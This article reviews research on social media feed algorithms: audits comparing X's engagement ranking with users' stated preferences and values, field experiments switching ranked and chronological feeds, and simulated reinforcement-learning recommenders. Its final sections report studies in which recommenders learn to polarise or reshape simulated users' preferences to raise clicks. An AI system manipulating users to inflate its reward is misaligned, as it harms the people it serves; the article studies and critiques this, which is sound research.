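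Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 SD, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, 62 percent in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 percent. The ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. But they produced more of every emotion the researchers measured, including happiness, which rose by 0.12 SD.

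The ranking increased the time people spent on Twitter, but participants only slightly preferred its tweets to those in the chronological feed. The overall difference was 0.06 SD, enough to move someone in the middle of a group of 100 past about two others. They liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one, by 0.18 SD.

Users' ratings of individual political tweets largely contradict the idea that a ranked feed contains more anger than a chronological one because users like angry tweets. Comparing the content of the two feeds could not have tested this idea, since users might like angry tweets but have no way to ask for them except by following angry people.

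The audit captured feeds at single moments, so it missed any long-term influence of ranking on what people write or whom they follow. If ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, some of that anger would appear in the chronological feed too, and the audit could understate the effect. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users in general. The researchers had GPT-4 judge the tweets as well, and the effects it found were in the same direction as those based on readers' judgements.

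### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets became the stated-preference feed, with ties broken at random. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the ranked feed, and were less partisan.

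The improvement had a drawback, because the feed became less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much as before towards the other side. The engagement ranking had, if anything, shown readers more opposing views than the chronological feed did. Opponents wrote 16 percent of the political tweets in the engagement ranking and 11 percent of those in the chronological feed.

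The extra tilt towards the reader's own views may be partly avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed had much less of that hostility and no extra tilt. They also had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, whereas a real platform could choose from thousands of posts, including civil ones from opponents.

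### Nineteen values and the people who reply

Asking about individual posts shows whether people want them, but not whether a feed reflects what they care about in general. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranking with the values of 715 American users in September and October 2024. It used a standard psychological scheme of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, security and preservation of nature.

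A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and their feed of followed accounts, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in the For You feed. X's ranking favoured posts that expressed security, tradition or conformity to rules, and disfavoured posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature.

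Epstein and colleagues tested whether this suited users by comparing each person's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which the software amplified them. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Users had chosen accounts that roughly fitted their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the average correlation between their values and the ones X amplified was −0.15, and the feed matched Democrats' values much less closely than Republicans'.

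| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X amplified, repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values users thought X amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People in both parties thought the feed suited them better than it did. In the repeat study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so X may have been mildly aligned with their values and misaligned only with Democrats'. This would fit with *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a 2023 field experiment where the ranked feed made users' opinions more conservative.

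Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. In the version of the 2023 formula that the researchers cite, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argued in the replies to a post about traditional values would therefore see more posts like it, argue in the replies to some of those, and see still more.

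The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, so about 65 of these would be replies. The researchers also appear to have estimated how much X amplified each value across the whole sample. If so, a feed that favoured posts about order and tradition for everyone would produce the same gap between the parties, even if nobody's replies had changed their own feed. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed mechanism still needs a causal test with more data.

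Stanford University's press article about the research, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes too far in claiming that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the engagement in the study was likes and reposts, which matched people's values fairly well. The audit also predates X's changes to the reply weights, so it can't show how well the feed of late 2026 suits its users.

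### Why people engage with posts they do not want

Replies are an ambiguous sign of what users want to see. Someone who corrects a false claim about vaccines may be glad they did and still not want to see ten more such claims tomorrow. Similarly, Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, says in an interview in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that a click shows that someone opened an article, but not what they thought of it after reading it.

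Temptation is a different problem, because here people act against their own wishes. Using a model of a user with an impulsive and a reflective self, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only *p*, the chance that impulse takes over after any given item, then the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. As long as the user still gains something from a visit, the platform can lengthen the session by making the content a little more tempting, and the user will keep coming.

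In the earlier example, a user wanted ten items worth 2 each, and watching any item took time worth 1. The longest session this user will accept is twenty items, ten of them watched on impulse, which gives a total gain of zero.

Some temptation can be good for users if it comes with better content. Suppose that each item's value rises by 0.4 × *p*, perhaps because funnier clips are both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. The user's gain is then greatest when *p* is 0.5, at 11 instead of the 10 they would get with no temptation, and sessions average 11 items. But a platform that maximises session length would keep raising *p* until sessions averaged about 24 items, where the gain is again zero. The user's gain therefore rises with session length up to an average of 11 items and then falls, and session length alone doesn't show where this change happens.

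Return visits are better evidence of what users want than viewing time, because in this model the reflective self decides whether to come back. But the payment experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggested that in practice people also open apps out of habit, so return visits can mislead too.

The model explains the behaviour of a person who meant to watch ten clips and watched twenty better than it explains the vaccine argument, since the person arguing might, on reflection, endorse every reply they wrote. A platform could remove all the temptation from its feed and still misread replies as requests for more posts like the ones being answered.

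### Do surveys only measure good intentions?

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that survey respondents report the preferences that make them look good. Few people will tell a researcher that they enjoy watching strangers insult each other.

The answers in the Twitter audit don't look much like an attempt to make a good impression. Participants said they wanted fewer tweets from their political opponents and were content to keep seeing hostility toward them. Someone trying to appear fair-minded would have said the opposite. Participants also didn't condemn ranking in general, since they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. They may still have understated their taste for anger, or wanted to look loyal to their party.

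This objection applies more strongly to surveys of abstract values. Most people would probably rather describe themselves as caring than as eager for power, whatever they like to read. The answers in Epstein and colleagues' audit did predict which posts people liked and reposted. But reposts are public, and people may use them to flatter themselves in the same way.

Better evidence comes from what people do when they can plan ahead, as when Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let them limit their own future screen time. Setting a limit has consequences, so it also reveals a preference, which conflicts with the one the same person reveals while scrolling. If people will act on their wish to use social media less, that wish is at least partly sincere.

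Long-run use of the platforms also suggests that surveys record more than good intentions, because the answers help to predict who comes back. In 2019 Facebook removed predictions of quality, such as estimates of whether a post was clickbait, from some users' feeds, and those users ended up using the platform less, Stray told Hendrix. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking formula can increase the number of users who stay. However, this evidence comes partly from leaked documents and a private meeting, and outsiders can't check most of it.

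Stray argues that someone who returns to a service for months or years probably gets some value from it, and that ranking by engagement often makes a better product. The audits do not contradict this, because the problems they found were mainly with political posts and replies.

### Ranking by stated preference

Platforms can't ask every user about every post, so they give a short survey to a small sample of users. The survey asks questions such as whether a post was worth their time, and the platforms use the answers to train a model that predicts how any user would answer about any post. The prediction becomes another term in the ranking formula.

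Suppose the model predicts an 80 percent chance that the user in the earlier example would say they wanted to see the holiday photo, and a 30 percent chance for the politician's post. If the platform adds this probability to the 2023 scores with a weight of 3, the photo gets 0.37 + 2.40 = 2.77 and the politician's post gets 1.375 + 0.90 = 2.275, so the photo now ranks higher. With a weight of 2, the politician's post would still rank very slightly higher. A platform can therefore include surveys in its formula and barely change the feed.

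Many platforms already do some of this, but Milli and colleagues report that engagement still dominates. One reason is that there are far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict. Settings that let users adjust their feeds don't make up for this shortage, because only 1 or 2 percent of people use them, according to Stray. More people tap the small cross that dismisses a post on Facebook and Instagram, and those taps closely track what people say in surveys.

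A 2023 preprint of the Twitter audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues describes two ways researchers have tried to work around the shortage of survey data. One method uses passive engagement, such as viewing time, only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. The other uses no surveys and models when people return to the platform, on the theory that returning reflects their considered judgement.

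In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict both answers from a person's reactions to other articles. They then gave 6,488 new participants an article chosen for their actual preferences, for their ideal preferences, or at random.

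The two models picked different articles for 2,504 participants. Of those who got a recommendation based on their actual preferences, 52 percent chose to read it, compared with 40 percent of those who got one based on their ideal preferences. The first group also enjoyed the article more, by half a point on a seven-point scale. But the second group felt more strongly, by 0.7 points, that the article had left them better off, and thought their time better spent. They said they would pay about 19 percent more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

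This shows that a company can build such a system and that users can tell the difference. It is weaker evidence that users benefit. Each person read only one article, the payments were hypothetical, and people who say they would ideally read about personal finance may feel obliged to say afterwards that it helped them. The only real choice the experiment recorded was whether to read the recommended article, and that result counted against the system.

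In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the values audit, built a slider for each of the 19 values and reordered people's feeds to match their settings. The average correlation between the new order and the engagement ranking was only 0.06. People recognised the effect of a single slider 72.6 percent of the time, but only 61.5 percent when they used several, so precise control may be of limited use.

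Sliders could also make a feed more one-sided, as happened with the survey-based feed in the Twitter audit. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matched the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he suspected that many people want to see a range of views. Favouring posts that people on both sides rate well might help. Stray and his co-authors found that approval from a varied audience is often a sign of quality, and X already uses the idea in Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to posts.

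Platforms could also reduce hostility without asking users anything. In an eight-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 partisan American users of Bluesky, a rival to X, to one of three feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). A chronological feed and one designed to diversify what people saw both showed users less contentious content than an engagement-based feed did, and users still had a positive experience.

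For companies that sell advertising, the main obstacle is the risk of losing viewing time. That loss may be small. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and co-authors in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, for more than four years, told Hendrix that better-quality ranking there reduced engagement in the short term and took two years to produce a benefit. He said it was hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for an uncertain benefit later.

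## Switching feed algorithms on and off

Engagement ranking showed X users angrier political posts than they said they wanted. That does not mean the posts changed anyone's beliefs, because people can read posts they disagree with for years without being persuaded. To test whether feeds change political opinions, researchers can give randomly chosen users a different feed and compare their views with those of users whose feeds stayed the same. The two best-known experiments of this kind appear to contradict each other. One found that replacing the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram made no detectable difference to people's politics, and the other found that X's ranked feed moved people's politics to the right.

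### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics on a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one of them, Andrew Guess and co-authors gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed. More than 20,000 consenting users took part on each platform. The results appeared in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

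People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms, according to a summary by the science news service Scimex. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably change. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university, quotes the team as finding "limited evidence" of any effect on attitudes or on behaviour away from the platforms. In a companion experiment, the team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users. These users saw less than half as much political news and knew less about the news, but their attitudes again stayed the same.

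The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that the experiments on Meta's feeds, though large, were too small to settle the question. It puts the effect of the feed changes on hostility between parties at less than 0.03 SD after about six weeks, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1 SD. If a feed added 0.03 SD every six weeks and none of it faded, it would produce the whole rise in less than five years. Nobody has shown that effects add up like this, and the Integrity Institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much to the rise.

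### Emergency changes to the control feed

A second criticism is that the control group's ranked feed, the baseline for judging the chronological feed, was unusually cautious. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and co-authors had not reported these changes.

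Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during the period. In the original experiment, the ranked feed had 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed were untrustworthy, about 59 would be in the ranked feed. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked figure by 24 percent throughout, it would have been about 78 without them. The ranked feed would still have had fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological one, but the difference would have been 22 posts instead of 41. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their dates do not match exactly. A surge of false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

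Guess and co-authors had acknowledged in their paper that replacing the ranked feed with something other than a chronological one might have given different results. That caveat doesn't address Bagchi and colleagues' objection that the ranked feed itself changed halfway through the experiment.

The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the 2020 election, which cut the untrustworthy content in people's feeds by about 70 percent and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. A cut of 24 percent is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect on attitudes. But Meta's emergency measures also aimed to slow the spread of viral posts and tighten the moderation of inflammatory ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's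 Break Glass Measures*. Meta's usual feed may therefore have been more polarising than the one in the experiment for reasons unrelated to misinformation.

### X in 2023

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's cooperation because in 2023 any user could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks that summer. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing the final survey, and about 85 percent said they had mostly or always used the feed they were assigned. The main sample was 4,965 people.

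This design produced two experiments. Some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and some of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed switched it off. The rest of each group kept the feed they had. Meta's experiment had tested only switching the algorithm off.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime, made up 42.5 percent of the average person's priorities, compared with 37.8 percent among those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, unfavourably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard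 deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of a group of 100 about five places to the right.

The opinions of people who switched the algorithm off did not move back. They differed from those of people who kept it on by only 0.02 SD, which could easily be chance. Three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment as in the other half, enough to easily detect a change of 0.12 SD, so a small sample cannot explain the result.

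Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side, which matches the results of the experiments on Meta's platforms. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that views on a current issue are easier to shift in a few weeks than loyalty to a party. The shift in views seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

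### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to people following accounts that the algorithm shows them, which changes their chronological feed too. Suppose someone who reads X chronologically turns on the ranked feed, keeps seeing posts by a conservative activist they had never heard of, and follows the activist. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone they follow.

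The evidence supports several steps of this explanation. Volunteers ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3 percent and 26.7 percent. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. By the end, posts from conservative accounts were about 60 percent more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched, although only a small group ran the extension and could be compared this way. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

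After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on also looked much like those who had been using it all along:

| Percent | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Already used algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43–44 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 22–23 |
| Unfavourable to Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 40–41 |
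| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 10 |

The last column combines people who later switched the algorithm off with those who kept it on, because their answers hardly differed. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm has most of its effect early and the effect lasts.

This could reconcile the two studies. Most Facebook users in 2020 had presumably been reading a ranked feed for years and had already followed pages and joined groups it showed them. A chronological feed would reorder posts from sources they had found partly through the algorithm. Experiments that take people off a platform are also consistent with this explanation, because they cut off the followed accounts too. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In 2020 it appeared to reduce support for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

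Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but they may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. Meta's platforms and X also carry different material. The experiment did not directly test whether the new follows keep opinions from moving back. That would require switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, and removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of them.

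It is also unclear whether the users would object to the change in their views, because the experiment did not measure whether they endorsed it. They chose to follow the activists, and some may be glad to have found them, but they chose from a selection that X had ranked.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of news, the number of strangers' posts and the political balance. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only the ranking of posts expressing partisan animosity. Their study, published in *Science* in November 2025, used a browser extension to reorder X's ranked feed as people opened it, without X's involvement.

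A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The extension acted on posts that contained at least four of the eight. These posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. For the first three days it changed nothing. For the next seven, during the 2024 election campaign, it pushed these posts far down the feeds of one group. In a separate experiment, it added an average of about 11 such posts a day to the feeds of another group. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

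Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference was gone in the survey taken the day after the experiment.

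Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-degree change after a week of reordering with three years of change in the general US population. The estimate behind this striking comparison is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, or from about eleven weeks to nearly six years of national change on the same conversion.

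About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a platform could make its users more hostile to each other without most of them noticing.

Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the opposing party in one week, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect in seven weeks. The difference in how much they changed the feeds may explain this. The extension cut people's exposure to the hostile posts by 91 percent. A chronological feed still contains plenty of hostility, because people follow hostile accounts. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, hostile political tweets were only about a sixth less common in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. If warmth toward the opposing party rises in proportion to the hostility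 removed, switching feeds would change it by about 0.4 degrees, and neither experiment on X was large enough to detect that reliably.

The trial on Bluesky around the 2024 election compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

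### Intent, duration and newer feeds

Elon Musk's ownership of X may not explain the shift to the right, although he had owned the company for more than six months when Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment. He did not publicly endorse Trump until a year later, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues that the algorithm promoted whatever engaged people, which at that time happened to be more conservative. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which fits his explanation.

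However, an owner who deliberately favoured one side could produce a similar pattern, and researchers who see only the feed cannot tell whether it was deliberate. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, so the experiment cannot settle whether X manipulated anyone, though it does show that a feed can change political opinions.

No one knows how long the shift lasts. Gauthier and colleagues call the effects persistent because people kept following the same accounts and because switching the algorithm off changed nothing, but they did not survey anyone months later. Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment.

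*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used Facebook, X and Reddit with a browser extension that either kept the platforms' own rankings, for a control group, or applied one of five alternatives, such as moving constructive posts up or adding news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. People given the alternatives spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

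This result makes the earlier finding on Meta's platforms less reassuring, because those experiments could have missed an effect as small as 0.027 SD. It is also evidence against the idea that feed effects keep building up. Six months of altered feeds did not move people further than Piccardi and colleagues had moved them in a week, although the changes were different and the extension could not change feeds on people's phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, since people who write posts would then have less reason to be hostile. An experiment on scattered users cannot measure that effect, because everyone else keeps posting as before.

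None of these experiments covered TikTok, and the feeds they tested have since changed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) gives one example. X has rebuilt its ranking system since 2023, and its Following tab is no longer chronological by default, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to make sure that the chronological group's feed was in fact chronological.

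Platforms seldom agree to such experiments, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Browser extensions let researchers test current feeds without the platforms' permission, but only for people who read their feeds in a desktop browser. To test feeds on phones, researchers would still need the platforms' help.

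## Simulated recommenders that learn to change what users like

X's ranked feed shifted some users' opinions in 2023, although its formula scored each post only by the immediate reactions it was likely to get. A recommender trained on rewards over many steps has an added incentive to change its users, because making them easier to please can raise its later scores. Researchers have mostly studied this incentive with simulated users, because they can measure those users' tastes exactly and change them without harming anyone.

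### Why outrage pays over ten steps

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item at a time and earns a point for every click. The user clicks on news with probability 0.5, however much of it they see. They click on outrage with probability 0.4 at first, but each outrage post they see raises this by 0.1, up to 0.9. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the recommender shows only news or only outrage.

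| Items shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from news | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Clicks from outrage | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

A system that looks one step ahead always picks news, because a news post gets 0.5 expected clicks and a first outrage post gets 0.4. Over three steps the totals are equal, and over four or more, outrage gets more clicks, because the later outrage posts gain many times the 0.1 clicks lost on the first.

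Engineers often make a system value later clicks less than immediate ones, but that doesn't help much here. If the session has no fixed end, recommending outrage still yields more total value as long as the system values a click at more than about 51 percent of a click one step earlier.

Looking only one step ahead doesn't fully protect users either. Many recommenders show some items at random to find out what users like. If this one happened to show outrage twice, the chance of a click would rise to 0.6, and it would choose outrage every time from then on.

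Systems that look further ahead usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that lead to the most reward in total. In symbols, training looks for the rule for choosing items that maximises

E[ Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ], summed over *t* = 1, …, *H*.

Here *a*ₜ is the item shown at step *t*, *θ*ₜ is the user's preferences at that moment, and *s*ₜ is everything else about the situation. *R* is the reward, such as a click, *H* is the number of steps, and E means the average over chance events. What comes next depends on what the system does now:

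(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁) is drawn from *P*( · | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The system's choices can therefore change users' preferences. This can matter even if the system has no concept of a preference, because it only has to learn that some sequences of posts lead to more clicks than others.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of the result for a simple case in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, changing the user is the optimal strategy over a long enough horizon. In the example, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.5 without it.

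A longer horizon can also remove a bad incentive, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which gets the next click but loses the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that no horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

### Short-sighted systems that act as if they plan ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that even if engineers reward a recommender only for the next click, the training method can bring back the incentive to change users. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. For example, a news service might drive away its moderate readers, leaving readers who are easier to predict.

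Their simplest test of a reward-seeking program involves no users. At each step, the program chooses whether to cooperate, which lowers its current reward by half a point but adds one point to its reward at the next step. A program that maximises only its current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the programs often cooperated. A copy that cooperated at the previous step tends to have a higher score when the copies are compared, so the selection favours cooperators, although no copy is ever rewarded for thinking ahead. One short-sighted program failed the test even without this selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent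 of the time, apparently because it usually repeated its last action and so learned from the reward for its previous choice as if its present choice had earned it.

In a second simulation, a small neural network chose the top story for a news service by predicting what each reader would click. Readers became more interested in whatever topic they saw at the top, and visited more or less often depending on how much they liked it. Krueger and colleagues ran this 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it made readers' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

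The extra change appeared only in networks that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly. Less accurate networks changed their readers less with the selection than without it, so a test on a weak system could miss the problem.

The researchers built both kinds of change into the simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how easily real readers change. But they did find that a new training method can increase a recommender's effect on its users even when its objective stays the same. As a remedy, they repeatedly moved the programs between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

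### A recommender that polarised users before pleasing them

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which a program had 30 chances to recommend a political post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users started with preset tastes. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of each other kind. Whenever a partisan user saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75 percent. This rule was a much simplified version of findings from studies in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more partisan.

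The program's only inputs were how many posts of each kind it had shown and how many clicks they had received. It used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each choice and, in a problem this small, should eventually find the best strategy.

With left-wing users, the program learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now liked much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not become polarised in this simulation, and the program showed them what they already liked. It used the same three phases with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

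The polarising strategy got only about as many clicks as a simple program that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their program kept learning the polarising strategy even though less manipulative ones did nearly as well. The result also suggests that a platform might lose very few clicks by forbidding such strategies, at least if real users behave like the simulated ones.

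Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a precise test for what they call "user tampering". It compares the real system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two systems would choose differently in any situation, the real one is exploiting its influence on the user. The test distinguishes a recommender that shows right-wing posts because the user likes them from one that shows them to make the user angrier.

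### Predicting a shift before it happens

In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. A company doesn't know those rules for its customers and would rather not learn them by releasing a harmful recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, therefore trained a neural network to learn them from records of what users had seen and chosen. The network could predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before its release. The method relied on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

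The experiment used simulated users, with 7,500 histories of ten choices each as training data. These users tended to adopt preferences that the recommender made convenient, and their choices were easier to predict under some preferences than others. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by steering users towards preferences that made their choices easier to predict.

To decide which changes to discourage, Carroll and colleagues did not try to say what a good change would be. They named two outcomes they considered fairly safe. In one, the user's preferences stay as they began. In the other, the preferences change as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which serves as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system then maximises the total over time of

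*r*(*u*ₜ) + *r*(*u*₀) + *r*(*u*ₜ, random),

where *r* measures how much the item the user chose would appeal to someone with the given preferences. The three terms use the preferences the user has now, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have had under random recommendations. A recommender that changes users a great deal may score well on the first term, but it will usually do badly on the other two.

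| Total appeal of the chosen items, judged by | One step ahead | Long run | Long run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but the items users chose were worth about nothing by the standards they had started with. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, which seems too generous. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, to below what the one-step system achieved, and a company that depends on advertising revenue would probably not accept that voluntarily.

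The method did almost as well when the recommender trained only on the neural network's predictions (a combined score of 15.52) as when it trained on the simulated users themselves (16.05). This is encouraging, because a company could not safely experiment on its customers in the same way. But Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which long-run training would lead to manipulation, and they say not every real setting will be like this. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and the simulated users had no such beliefs.

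### Which self should judge?

The penalty makes the result depend partly on the user's earlier preferences, and it is not obvious that it should. In the ten-step example, suppose the user values a post at their chance of clicking on it. With their initial preferences, they value ten outrage posts at 4.0 and ten news stories at 5.0, so they would object to the outrage. With their final preferences, they value the outrage posts at 9.0 and would be glad of them. If each post is valued by the user's preferences at the time they see it, the outrage posts total 7.5 and again score higher than the news.

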